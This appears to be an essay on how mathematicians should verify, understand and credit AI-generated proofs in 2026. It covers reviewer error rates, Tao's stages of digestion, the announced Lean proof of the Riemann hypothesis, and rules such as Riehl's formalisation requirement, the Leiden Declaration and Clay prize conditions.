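Suppose a reviewer passes 95% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. These numbers are invented, but they describe a fairly good reviewer. If 1,000 proofs arrive and a tenth of them are correct:

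- Of the 100 correct proofs, 95 pass.
- Of the 900 wrong proofs, 90 pass.

Suppose a reviewer passes 95% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. If an AI system writes 1,000 proofs and 100 are correct, the reviewer passes 95 correct proofs and 90 wrong ones, so a proof that passes has only a 51% chance of being correct. If 600 are correct, the reviewer passes 570 correct proofs and 40 wrong ones, and the chance rises to 93%.

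In the second batch of First Proof, 17 of 39 proofs were correct, if passing counts as correct. At that rate, a proof approved by this imaginary reviewer would have an 88% chance of being correct. GPT-6 Astra's first attempts at the Erdős conjectures succeeded twice in 68. At that rate, an approved proof would have only a 22% chance of being correct, assuming that every failed attempt produced something that looked like a proof. If a system reports its failures instead of submitting wrong proofs, the reviewer sees far fewer wrong proofs, so the proofs it does submit are more trustworthy even if it solves no more problems.

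A second reviewer helps a great deal if the two make unrelated mistakes. In the example with a tenth correct, about 90 of the 95 correct proofs pass again, but only 9 of the 90 wrong ones do, so confidence rises from 51% to 91%. If the second reviewer is instead a related model that accepts half of the wrong proofs the first accepted, 45 wrong proofs survive and confidence rises only to 67%. If the second model misses exactly the same errors as the first, its approval adds no confidence.

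Estimating these rates well for real AI reviewers would require a large set of proofs that experts have already judged. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test set from the second batch of First Proof, leaving out the weakest system's solutions and any on which the referees disagreed. That left 16 proofs, only 3 of them correct. Three examples are too few to estimate a reviewer's pass rate on correct proofs, and excluding the disputed proofs probably removed the ones that are hardest to judge.

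Generating proofs has become cheap. GPT-6 Astra's run on all ten problems in the third batch cost $36. Thirty experts then spent two days grading the five systems' answers.

### AI systems as critics

An AI system is much easier to use safely for finding mistakes in a proof than for confirming that the proof is correct. If the system reports that line 12 of page 340 doesn't follow, an expert can check that step without trusting the system, but if it reports that a long proof is correct, she has to check the whole proof to be sure.

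On 20 November 2026, the day Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Ravi Vakil posted on his blog a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Vakil published it a year earlier than planned, and the number theorist Brian Conrad had already been reading it for months. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems they had found "with the assistance of different AI models".

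Referees' favourite method is to compare a result with what is known, but that couldn't have exposed a mistake in this draft, because its conclusion agreed with a theorem that Lean had accepted the same day. Readers had to look for a faulty step in 940 pages, which AI models can search overnight. Some reported problems may turn out to be misreadings or gaps that Masullo can fill, but he and other specialists can settle each one by looking at the passage.

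A bad critic wastes people's time. An author may still be glad to receive ten error reports if nine are false alarms and the tenth identifies a fatal mistake. An editor who receives thousands of such reports about hundreds of papers will find them less welcome, so critics also need a low rate of false alarms. Igor Rivin's automated survey of preprints showed this danger, because nobody could tell how many of the errors it reported were real.

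*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares the two uses of AI on 59 invalid and 35 valid solutions to First Proof problems. In the first, a model votes 15 times on whether to reject a whole solution. In the second, it votes 15 times on whether a particular proposed error is substantial, and a single error with enough support is grounds for rejecting the solution. The second method gives an expert a specific claim to check. But the study used another AI model to decide which proposed errors were real, so the same mistake made by both models would count as a success.

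A critic's failure to find an error in a proof is weaker evidence than a report of one. If AI models search a proof for errors and find none, confidence in the proof should rise only to the extent that they would probably have found a mistake had there been one. Researchers could measure this by planting subtle errors in correct proofs and counting how many the models catch, although planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

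### Whether a language model's proof can justify belief

Some philosophers would say that these measurements are irrelevant. Duede and Davey hold that nobody can gain a priori knowledge from a language model alone, because its workings are opaque. If mathematical justification must be a priori, then a reader who hasn't checked the model's proof has no mathematical reason to believe the theorem. She has only the model's past record to go on, and that is empirical evidence, however good it becomes.

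This argument applies only to proofs that the reader takes on trust. If she follows every step herself, the steps are her reasons for believing the result, and it makes no difference whether a person, a model or chance produced the text.

Reliabilists reply that a belief can be justified because it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if nobody understands the process. Mathematicians can't see inside a colleague's brain either, and they trust her because her theorems have held up, which is also a reason based on experience. If this kind of reason isn't good enough, almost nobody was justified in believing the classification of finite simple groups before 2026.

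A defender of the first argument can answer that a colleague shares our training and can be questioned at a blackboard, so we have grounds to think she reasons as we do. That is a real advantage, but it matters here as evidence that she is reliable, and such evidence can accumulate for a machine too. The argument therefore supports caution about present models much better than it supports the claim that an AI system's proof can never be taken on trust.

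The reply has its own weakness, because it depends on a definite process being reliable. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced a false proof about heat flow when working alone, but did most of the work for a correct one inside ProofCouncil. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems in one test, and an early version resolved two of 68 in another. A colleague builds up a single record over decades, but a model's record depends on its version, its instructions and the kind of problem, and much of it is out of date within months. To accept an unread AI proof based on a record, someone needs a record of that particular system's successes and failures on problems of similar difficulty.

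## Whether a proof must be understood to be accepted

An AI system with a flawless record would give mathematicians good reason to believe its next theorem, but they couldn't learn from that record why the theorem is true or how to prove similar ones. Some mathematicians and philosophers want a person to be able to explain a proof before the community accepts it. Others think certainty is enough and explanations can come later.

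### Knowing that, knowing why and knowing how

The short proof that two even numbers have an even sum gives a reader three things. She learns that the statement is true, which a reliable friend could also have told her. She sees why it is true, since 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). She also learns a method that works for multiples of 3 or any other whole number.

Checking a proof line by line doesn't guarantee an explanation, whether a person or a kernel does the checking. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls that his adviser gave him a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad in 1985. Fortnow spent many hours on it, until he felt he had checked every step. His adviser then asked for the intuition instead of the details, and Fortnow "had nothing". He understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different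 proof of it.

Alfred Kempe's readers had the opposite experience. They learned a method that mathematicians still use, from a proof that didn't work.

### Thurston and Rav on what proofs are for

William Thurston made the best-known case for understanding in a 1994 essay. He measured mathematicians' success by whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math", a passage that Tao quotes with approval. Thurston thought Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four-colour theorem was controversial because people wanted to know why the theorem was true, not because many doubted it.

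Thurston's own career gave him another example. As a young man he quickly proved several major theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Other mathematicians then left the subject, and some advised students to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out". The theorems were right, but few people could learn his way of thinking from the papers. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching his ideas.

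That later work drew the opposite complaint. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn gave one of Thurston's theorems about three-dimensional spaces as an example of how a great insight with incomplete proofs can become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration". In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) cite the episode as a warning that an argument can be illuminating and still fail to establish its conclusion.

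The mathematician Yehuda Rav went further than Thurston in arguing, in 1999, that proofs matter more than theorems, which he likened to headlines. He imagined an oracle that could say at once whether any mathematical statement is true. As Weatherall and Wolfson explain, Rav thought this would be a formalist's utopia and the end of mathematics, because people invent new concepts and methods while they search for proofs. He valued the methods that came out of failed attempts to prove Goldbach's conjecture more than knowing whether it is true.

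Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, thinks that AI agents equipped with proof checkers have made Rav's oracle real, but the comparison is only partly right. Rav's oracle gives a one-word answer, and DeMillo and Lipton say much the same of an unreadable machine proof. A proof in Lean contains every step, so any new method it uses is in the code for people to find. Rav also assumed that people would stop looking for proofs once they had the answer, but Gauss kept finding new proofs of quadratic reciprocity long after he knew it was true.

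### Tao's five stages

In his August 2026 essay, based on a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao asks what mathematicians want when they solve problems. He begins with the goal of solving as many as possible, and adds a stage whenever he finds a way to meet the goal without helping mathematics:

1. **Generation.** Someone produces a proof. With no further requirement, wrong proofs would count too, and mathematicians already receive a steady stream of those by email.
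2. **Verification.** People or a proof assistant check it. But perhaps nobody understands the verified proof, including the people who prompted the AI system.
3. **Exposition.** Someone explains it clearly. Other mathematicians may still ignore it.
4. **Digestion.** Other mathematicians come to understand and value the result, and build it into their own work.
5. **Canonicalisation.** The result enters textbooks in its natural generality, with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

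Mathematicians used to be able to judge progress by solved problems alone, because whoever solved a hard problem had usually developed a technique that others learned and later taught to students. Tao expects AI to weaken this connection, because people who pursue one measure too hard tend to lose what it was meant to measure.

Tao also expects the stages to move at very different speeds. Proofs will pile up faster than people can verify them, verified proofs faster than people can write them up, and papers faster than volunteers can referee them. AI systems may get much better at exposition, but digestion requires other people to change how they think, and authors can't do that for them. Tao considers this last stage the slowest and most valuable. Many applications have to wait for it, and AI systems learned mathematics from the textbooks it produced.

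He therefore adds a rule of thumb to the recommendations of the Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement on AI and mathematics. His rule is that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result shouldn't publish it. He would call a proof incomplete if nobody can explain it properly, even after a proof assistant has accepted it.

Tao seems to mean that work which fails this rule is unfinished, not that the theorem is doubtful. He has already dealt with truth at the verification stage. The rule would be a poor test of truth, because Kempe could have given an excellent talk on his flawed proof in 1880, and someone who finds a correct proof may explain it badly.

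The rule also allows proofs found by an AI system. On 8 September, Tao (2026) described a phone call in which Tristan Buckmaster explained the key ideas of a new result about fluids, obtained with significant help from AI. The proof starts with a simple flow and repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples. The existing flow makes each new ripple grow enormously, but the ripples hardly disturb the flow. From this description, a specialist can start to consider which other equations would allow the same trick.

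In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) says that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain it to the field, including which steps are new and which are well known. If an important idea was badly explained the first time, the next author who uses it should explain it better. She points out that journals enforced these demands long before OpenAI released its papers in October. Fortnow replies that human authors often failed to meet them, especially in early drafts.

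### The case for accepting now and explaining later

Scientists and engineers mostly need mathematics to be reliable. An engineer can safely use a true inequality without knowing why it holds, but relying on a false one puts her in danger. Within mathematics, Thomas Hales's Flyspeck project also prioritized reliability by checking a proof that people already believed. In Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), Fortnow asks whether people board a plane because they understand the physics or because flying has a good safety record. He was writing about guarantees for learning algorithms, but the question applies equally well to theorems that several independent proof-checking kernels have verified.

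People can also draw consequences from a theorem before they understand its proof. Gary Miller's primality test, for example, depends on the generalised Riemann hypothesis being true, not on how it is proved. If number theorists waited for a readable proof before using the hypothesis, they would be ignoring something they had excellent reason to believe.

There is precedent for most of a field relying on a theorem for years without understanding its proof. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, the result behind probabilistically checkable proofs, even after hearing its authors lecture on it. He trusted them and whoever else had read it. Irit Dinur later found a much better proof. This example is consistent with Tao's rule, since the authors could explain their work.

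AI systems can also help explain proofs. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, reports that Fortnow got a clearer version of OpenAI's hard-to-read proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by asking Claude to rewrite it. The conjecture concerns the limits of approximate solutions to optimisation problems. Gasarch predicts that people will understand the AI-generated proofs, correct them where necessary and write enlightening accounts of them, but that this will take time.

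Tao worries that a machine's proof may convey less insight than a human's. In an online debate, Lean Zulip's *Discussion* (2025), he argued that human authors learn from failed attempts and from comparing strategies, and that some of this insight shapes how they write the proof. Eric Vergo answered that an AI system's failed attempts are easier to recover, because a computer can store all of them while people forget and wipe their blackboards. Tao agreed that such records could be valuable, and said he had sometimes found those from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI system, more interesting than the final results. But his later essay points out that companies keep the inner workings of their models secret, so outsiders may never see these records.

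A promise to explain later also depends on someone wanting to do the work. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. He also wrote that the answer would make little difference to weather forecasting, because people who simulate fluids already know from experience what their methods can do. The argument from engineering is therefore weak for this problem, whose main value lay in what people might learn by solving it. It is stronger for the Riemann hypothesis, which many other theorems assume.

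### How quickly people digested the proofs of 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the largest possible number to grow only slightly faster than n, but the model found arrangements with far more pairs. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that five mathematicians published a short version of the argument the same day. They had checked it themselves and traced its main ideas to earlier work. Will Sawin, one of the five, later worked out an explicit figure for the improvement.

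The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis took only slightly longer to simplify. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for it needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c above zero. In late October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic released proofs that this is false. In OpenAI's algorithm, the exponent is n multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero as n grows, in proportion to

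> log log n / √(log n).

The factor shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, this expression is still about 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰, so the result matters for theory but is of almost no use for solving real puzzles.

Fortnow described the response on 28 October in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted their own proofs, which were simpler but gave somewhat slower algorithms. Bernardo Subercaseaux had noticed that the result also gives a faster way for an ordinary computer to simulate one that can guess its answers. Fortnow hadn't verified the proof himself but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast". A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

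On 20 November Levent Alpöge and his collaborators announced three results on the same day. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao listed them from most to least digested:

| Result | What people could read that day |
|---|---|
| The Euler equations, for a fluid without viscosity, can break down with no outside force | A readable paper |
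| The Navier–Stokes equations can do the same | A paper with a clear strategy that still needed proper writing |
| The generalised Riemann hypothesis | Lean code only |

All three came with Lean proofs, so the ranking has little to do with certainty. A specialist could already see the plan of the Navier–Stokes proof, which was to construct an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact one lies nearby. No such plan was visible for the Riemann hypothesis. Tao could say only that the proof seemed to use the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands programme, a network of links between number theory and symmetry. He expected that the proof would take some time to digest, but was glad that there was at least a human author to ask.

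Alpöge had written versions of the Riemann proof, but they ran to more than 250,000 pages and he didn't release them. Reading them at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected it to take years to distil the ideas, and Konstantin Kakaes wrote in Quanta Magazine that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

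People started working on an explanation of the proof at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into fourteen components and describes it as one hard estimate followed by two well-understood steps. Roughly, a zero to the right of the line where the zeros should lie would cause large swings in certain sums over the primes. The estimate limits how high a combination of these sums can rise over long stretches of numbers, which rules out such a zero. The zeros in question come in mirror-image pairs across the line, so there can't be any to the left either.

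This explains how the proof ends, but the hard part is the estimate. By 22 November Rubinstein had posted a 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other statements in the language of classical number theory, but doesn't fully prove any of them.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude released a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems. A compact edition has about 76,000 lines and a more readable one about 300,000, compared with 17 million in the original. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted the compact edition the next day. Even the readable edition has fewer lines than Flyspeck, although it can draw on Mathlib. The size of the first proof was therefore a poor guide to how much argument is needed. A shorter Lean proof is still not an explanation, but anyone trying to write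 one has far less to work through.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was easier to understand because it came with a paper, and other specialists could rebuild the algorithm from its main ideas. Rebuilding the Riemann proof requires knowing much of the number theory of the past fifty years. Five days of compression made the code shorter, but readers still need that background.

### Correct proofs that teach nobody anything

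Weatherall and Wolfson claim that a proof can be valuable without being correct, and that correctness alone doesn't make it valuable. Kempe's proof, which was useful but incorrect, supports the first part of this claim. A correct proof that nobody can learn from would support the second. Weatherall and Wolfson conclude that producing correct proofs is not by itself a contribution to mathematics.

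The claim about value is persuasive, but the conclusion is too strong. Alpöge's code made a contribution by removing an assumption from many existing theorems, even though nobody could yet explain it. Weatherall and Wolfson also say explicitly that they don't centre their discussion on justification, so their argument gives no reason to doubt a theorem that Lean has checked. They acknowledge that many defenders of the Standard View would agree that mathematics needs more than correctness.

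De Toffoli and Duede similarly distinguish logical proofs, which a machine can check, from intelligible proofs, which people can understand and use. In the past, a proof was usually both, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first understanding some of the ideas that made the theorem true. They accept that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result makes the answer certain, but they say the result is not yet clearly a solution.

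In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) calls a Lean proof a certificate and contrasts it with a demonstration, which shows someone why a statement is true. Mathematicians accept theorems every day without reading the proofs, but he argues that they could read them if they wanted to, much as the holder of a promissory note can redeem it. They would have to take an unreadable proof on faith. In his view, the turning point will come when mathematicians accept a proof that nobody could ever follow. He thinks they should refuse, because their acceptance is the one thing AI companies need and can't produce for themselves.

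In a note, Gamburd writes that the certificate settles whether a statement is true, while the community decides "whether it is yet mathematics". He wants mathematicians to withhold only the second judgment. The note is more careful than his main text, which compares a certified theorem to a miracle that a sovereign commands people to believe. Unlike a sovereign, who can declare anything to be a miracle, Anthropic can't make a sound kernel accept a false theorem.

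It is also hard to tell whether a proof is unreadable or just hasn't been read yet. The Riemann proof seemed plainly unreadable on 20 November, but within a week there was an edition intended for readers. The length of a first proof doesn't show whether a short one exists. If mathematicians had rejected the theorem because its proof was unreadable, they might have had to reverse that decision five days later.

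### Belief, credit and the word "accepted"

Very little of this dispute is about whether formally checked theorems are true. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the Riemann proof while looking to later work to explain it. Tao called it a proof the day it appeared, before anyone had digested it. Gamburd, De Toffoli and Duede grant that formal checking can establish that a theorem is true.

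Understanding does affect belief when people aren't sure what the formal statement means. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs, including a counterexample to a conjecture of Alain Connes about infinite groups. Within a day, a critic argued that the groups in the counterexample lacked a property the conjecture requires. Others found an apparent mistake in the criticism, which looked machine-generated. Kallel and El Louadi report that the dispute was still unresolved four weeks later. The formal statement was only 223 lines long, but it included 22 new definitions that only someone who knows both Lean and a specialised branch of algebra can check. OpenAI's records listed only AI reviewers.

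Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with the Erdős conjecture, for which five experts had explained the argument on the first day. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Erdős conjecture is about points one unit apart, which anyone can understand. But an expert who can explain why a counterexample works will usually notice if it is a counterexample to the wrong conjecture. People had vetted Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis long before Alpöge used it, so his readers could do without an expert to catch that kind of mistake.

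Some of the disagreement comes from the word "accepted". If an accepted theorem is one that mathematicians treat as proved and use in their own work, people can accept the Riemann hypothesis without understanding its proof, as Fortnow accepted the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Tao uses the word for a later stage, when other mathematicians have digested the result and value it. The Riemann hypothesis could therefore be accepted in the first sense before it is accepted in the second.

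Credit is the harder question because changing the vocabulary won't settle it. Tao wants mathematicians to give less prestige to whoever solves a problem first and more to the people who explain, referee and organise the results. Gamburd says the economist Robin Hanson suggested rewarding people who supply the missing understanding after an AI system has proved a theorem. Hanson withdrew the idea within hours because mathematicians have much more practice agreeing on whether a proof is correct than on who has explained one well.

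## Rules for accepting AI-generated proofs

Mathematicians have proposed several rules for AI-generated proofs since late 2025. Terence Tao, for example, thinks authors shouldn't publish a result they can't explain in an expert-level talk. Mathlib and the Clay Mathematics Institute already have a few other rules in force. Some rules are meant to keep false theorems out of the literature, while others are meant to save referees' time, credit the right people or make sure that somebody understands the proof. A rule that serves one of these aims can interfere with another.

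### A formal proof for every AI-generated text

Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, proposed the strictest rule in a talk in November 2025. Riehl would not count an AI-generated text as a proof unless it met two conditions:

1. It comes as an ordinary written text together with a formalisation of all its definitions, theorems and proofs.
2. A proof assistant has accepted the formalisation, and human experts have refereed both the formalisation and the text.

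Riehl edits a journal in a field where papers are long, technical and hard to referee. She worried because much of what the best language models write is pretty good and "all of it looks good", but one small error can lead an argument to a false conclusion. In one of her examples, a student asked Gemini about orthogonal matrices, matrices whose transpose is their inverse. Gemini defined them correctly but then stated that the zero matrix, which has no inverse, is one of them. She accepted that her rule would slow progress in the near term, but thought it would make AI systems more reliable in the long run.

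The rule would have stopped the three papers that OpenAI retracted from its October 2026 release, since none came with Lean code. By Xena's figures, it would also have held back nearly 400 others, or about 130 for each retraction. Whether that is too many depends on how many of those papers contain undiscovered mistakes.

Riehl said in her talk that formalising a paper took "monumental human effort", but AI systems now do it in days. Refereeing takes no less work than it did then, and her rule adds to it, because referees have to read two versions of the argument and notice where they differ. Her own 87-page preprint, which came with a formal proof, was still waiting for a referee's report when she gave the talk.

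In *Emily Riehl, proof validation of AI-generated math*, an online discussion among category theorists, Blanchard and Capucci (2025) liked the proposal but saw two difficulties. Blanchard assumed that proofs by people would be exempt, so one was that somebody would have to decide whether a text was artificially generated. That is hard when a person and an AI both contributed. Ernest Ryu's proof about Nesterov's method used steps from ChatGPT that he had selected and checked himself, and it isn't obvious whether it would count as artificially generated.

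Matteo Capucci pointed out that the rule is stricter than the one for people but defended the difference. Mathematicians have been trained to a common standard and stake their reputations on what they publish. Neither is true of a language model, and it produces too much for anyone to check by hand. The usual signs of careful work are also unreliable in AI-written prose. These are good reasons for a double standard at present. Because they concern reliability, they would also support exempting an AI system with a long, well-documented record of reliable proofs, and asking a careless human author for a formal proof.

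Others in the discussion thought Riehl's rule guarded against the wrong danger. Kevin Carlson expected that correctness would become easy to establish but importance would remain hard to judge. John Baez predicted that if universities and journals came to value formal proofs highly, people would produce many rigorous proofs of boring results. Blanchard answered that the rule also calls for human referees, who can reject a paper for being dull. However, referees would still have to spend time on a dull paper before rejecting it.

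Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't satisfy Riehl's rule. Several kernels have accepted it, but he hasn't released a full written version, and no referees have vetted one. Taken literally, the rule means that the Riemann hypothesis still has no proof, although there is hardly any doubt that it is true. Requiring a written text therefore adds little assurance of correctness in this case. The requirement makes more sense as a way to protect understanding, which Riehl calls "the real point of what we do".

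### Disclosure, authorship and responsibility

In September 2025 about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others met in Leiden to discuss the mechanisation of mathematics. A working group of 16 people spent the next eight months on a statement, which they published on 2 June 2026. In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), Jarod Alper, Michael Barany and their colleagues make recommendations to mathematicians, their organisations and governments. Those for individual mathematicians include the following:

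- Authors should disclose their use of AI and other software in a separate section of the paper. Referees should follow the publisher's guidelines. If these allow AI, referees should explain how they used it and take responsibility for any significant recommendation.
- Human authors alone are responsible for the correctness of the arguments and the accuracy of the citations.
- Credit belongs to people and "should not be given to automated systems".
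- Authors should make an effort to find the sources that made a result possible, and say so in the paper if they can't.
- Authors should make refereeing easier by giving precise references and, "where feasible and appropriate", formal proofs.

The working group worried that AI systems produce plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct ones, and that they often fail to cite the work they draw on. It also objected to companies announcing results in press releases or blog posts before other mathematicians could evaluate them. The Leiden Declaration therefore asks mathematical organisations to insist on publication in peer-reviewed venues. DeMillo and Lipton make the same complaint about OpenAI's October papers, arguing that posting a result is not the same as submitting it to the community for vetting.

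The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it, but it isn't binding. It leaves the details of disclosure to journals and publishers, many of which already have guidelines, and urges professional societies to take the lead on new ones. The new guidelines might require authors to describe the central arguments in their own words or have a paper reviewed before submitting it. Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* quotes the union's secretary general, Christoph Sorger, as saying he doesn't expect "every colleague to agree with every sentence".

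The two specialists who took responsibility for ChatGPT's proofs about Banach spaces did much of what the declaration calls for, which relies on a named person having checked the argument. Riehl also wants a proof assistant's kernel to check it. Nobody has formalised the Banach space arguments, so they would not count as proofs under her rule.

Trusting a named person works only if that person can check the argument. The *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Association for Human Mathematics, 2026) says that no human can reasonably claim to be responsible for Alpöge's code, or even to understand it. If that is right, nobody could publish the proof under the declaration's rules.

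The association is right about understanding, at least on the day it wrote, but a person can take responsibility for a proof without fully understanding it. When Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson published their proof of the Kepler conjecture, they took responsibility for calculations that no person could repeat by hand. Alpöge can likewise answer for the formal statement, for the checks and for correcting any mistakes. He can't yet explain every step, and a journal that wants its authors to do so should ask for this directly.

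OpenAI departed from the authorship rule more openly by naming itself as the author of its October papers, which leaves readers with no particular person to ask about them. Benjamin Friedman, on Proofs and Prompts, calls it highly unusual for a company to be considered the author of a mathematical article.

The best objection to the rule that only people can be authors is that it can make the record less accurate. Under the rule, the obvious candidate for author of Claude's August 2026 theorem about the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis is the Anthropic employee who prompted Claude. But this person had no mathematical training, so naming them would credit them with mathematics they didn't do and make them responsible for an argument they couldn't judge. The working group answers that AI may obscure the human labour behind a result but doesn't replace it. On that view, much of the credit belongs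 to the number theorists whose methods Claude used, so thorough citations matter more than who is listed as author.

### Human approval for Mathlib

Mathlib's reviewers are volunteers, and in September 2025 they already had nearly 2,000 proposed changes to deal with. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* allows AI, but contributors must explain which tools they used and how, because AI tools make different mistakes from people, and reviewers find them more easily when they know what to look for. Contributors must also understand all the code they submit and be able to vouch for it. The guide warns that those who don't are leaving the real work to others, and that their contributions may do more harm than good. In March 2026, the guide said that AI-written code fell far short of Mathlib's standards for generality, style and fit with the rest of the library.

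Anyone with useful comments may review a proposed change, but only a maintainer can give final approval. An AI system's review can therefore help the maintainers but can't get code into the library. In February 2026 Joseph Myers suggested using AI for the more mechanical parts of reviewing to save the maintainers time. Morrison replied in *botbaki* (2026) that a tool for this already existed.

Tao thinks journal editors could use AI in a similar way, to pick out submissions with missing citations or incoherent writing, as they now use software to detect plagiarism. He doesn't think it can replace human referees, because passing a filter is no substitute for acceptance by other mathematicians.

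There is also a strong technical reason to keep people in charge of Mathlib's definitions, which a kernel takes as given. If one AI system had written the definition behind Alpöge's theorem and another had approved it, the Lean and Mathlib communities would have had to check the definition before certifying the result.

The obvious drawback is delay. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, thequantummilkman discusses a proposal by Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin to divert AI-generated contributions to a separate library called "merely true". The maintainers could then spend their time on Mathlib while others still used the AI-written theorems.

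### How fast to formalise the rest of mathematics

Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, argues that AI systems can now translate mathematics on a large scale and should formalise the whole literature at once, in a single library that people could search and check.

Morrison, Commelin and five other Lean experts replied in October. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, share the goal but don't want to rush it. They write that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all". Their main example is the AI company Math Inc.'s code for Maryna Viazovska's theorems on sphere packing. The people already working on a formal proof tried to clean up the code for the eight-dimensional case, found it wasn't worth the effort, and discarded it. They then did the formalization properly, still with plenty of help from AI.

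Avigad and colleagues argue that nobody seriously doubted these theorems, so a formal proof is valuable only if people can use it to do more mathematics. They make an exception for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem because it was new and its written proof was mostly incomprehensible, so the Lean code did settle whether the result was right.

*Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026) recommends ten values for formalisation projects. Projects should build on libraries that people manage, review additions in public, avoid duplication and keep their code compatible with new versions of Lean. They should also meet their standards from the start rather than plan to fix bad code later. The paper says that most of mathematics could be formalised within three years. It calls for support for both Mathlib and Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems write and other AI systems review, so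 it doesn't insist that a person review every line.

Their warning is persuasive for a shared library, where thousands of later proofs may depend on an awkward definition, but less so for checking old theorems. Axiom's 43 million lines on the classification of finite simple groups may be unpleasant to build on, but they exposed a false assertion that specialists had missed for forty years. A formalisation can be worth having for what it reveals about the literature, even if people later discard the code. The compact edition of the Riemann proof is some evidence that people can improve bad code later, though shortening a proof does not turn it into a well-organised library.

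### The Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year wait

Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute will consider a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for the million-dollar prize only after the proof has been published in a "Qualifying Outlet", at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians around the world have generally accepted it.

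Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's 2018 *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, a qualifying outlet for a solution is normally a refereed publication of worldwide repute, with named editors and a process that ensures experts verify the paper. The institute may relax these requirements if experts it has chosen advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. To judge whether mathematicians have accepted the solution, it may look at the articles, books, conferences and awards devoted to it. If the institute then decides to proceed, a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, examines the solution in detail.

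In early December 2026, Alpöge's proof was available only as code with a four-page note, so the two-year waiting period had not begun. A journal would find it hard to referee 17 million lines. The institute could use its exception, since the kernel checks give experts very good grounds to advise that the proof is correct. But the exception relaxes the requirements for the outlet, and the proof would still have to wait two years and gain general acceptance.

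The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), issued on 4 December, acknowledges that the rules date from a time when formal verification was far less developed, but says their principles remain valid and concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The 2018 rules don't mention understanding, but they let the institute interpret them as it sees fit, and it evidently reads "general acceptance" in something like Tao's sense. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as telling the BBC that "we haven't decided" about the prize.

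A two-year wait is too short to catch the mistakes in some written proofs. Alfred Kempe's proof survived for eleven years and Vladimir Voevodsky's false lemma for at least six. For Alpöge's code, a mistake would have to be in the formal statement or in the software, and people can test both without waiting for a journal.

The wait is easier to defend as a way to assign credit. The rules require the institute to pay special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that someone else published earlier, and allow it to share the prize with that person. People can't trace the main ideas of the Riemann proof to their sources until they have worked out what those ideas are. The rules also allow the prize to go to one person or several, but don't cover cases where an AI system did part of the work.

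None of this prevents a number theorist from using the theorem in the meantime.

### Where the rules conflict

| Rule | Status | What it mainly protects | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof for AI-generated texts | Proposed | Correctness | Referees' time |
| Disclosure of AI use | Recommended | Referees' time, credit | Suspicion of honest authors |
| Human authorship and responsibility | Recommended | Credit | An accurate record of who found the proof |
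| Approval by Mathlib's maintainers | In force | Correct definitions, reviewers' time | Slower growth of the library |
| High standards for all formal libraries | Proposed | Understanding | Later discovery of old errors |
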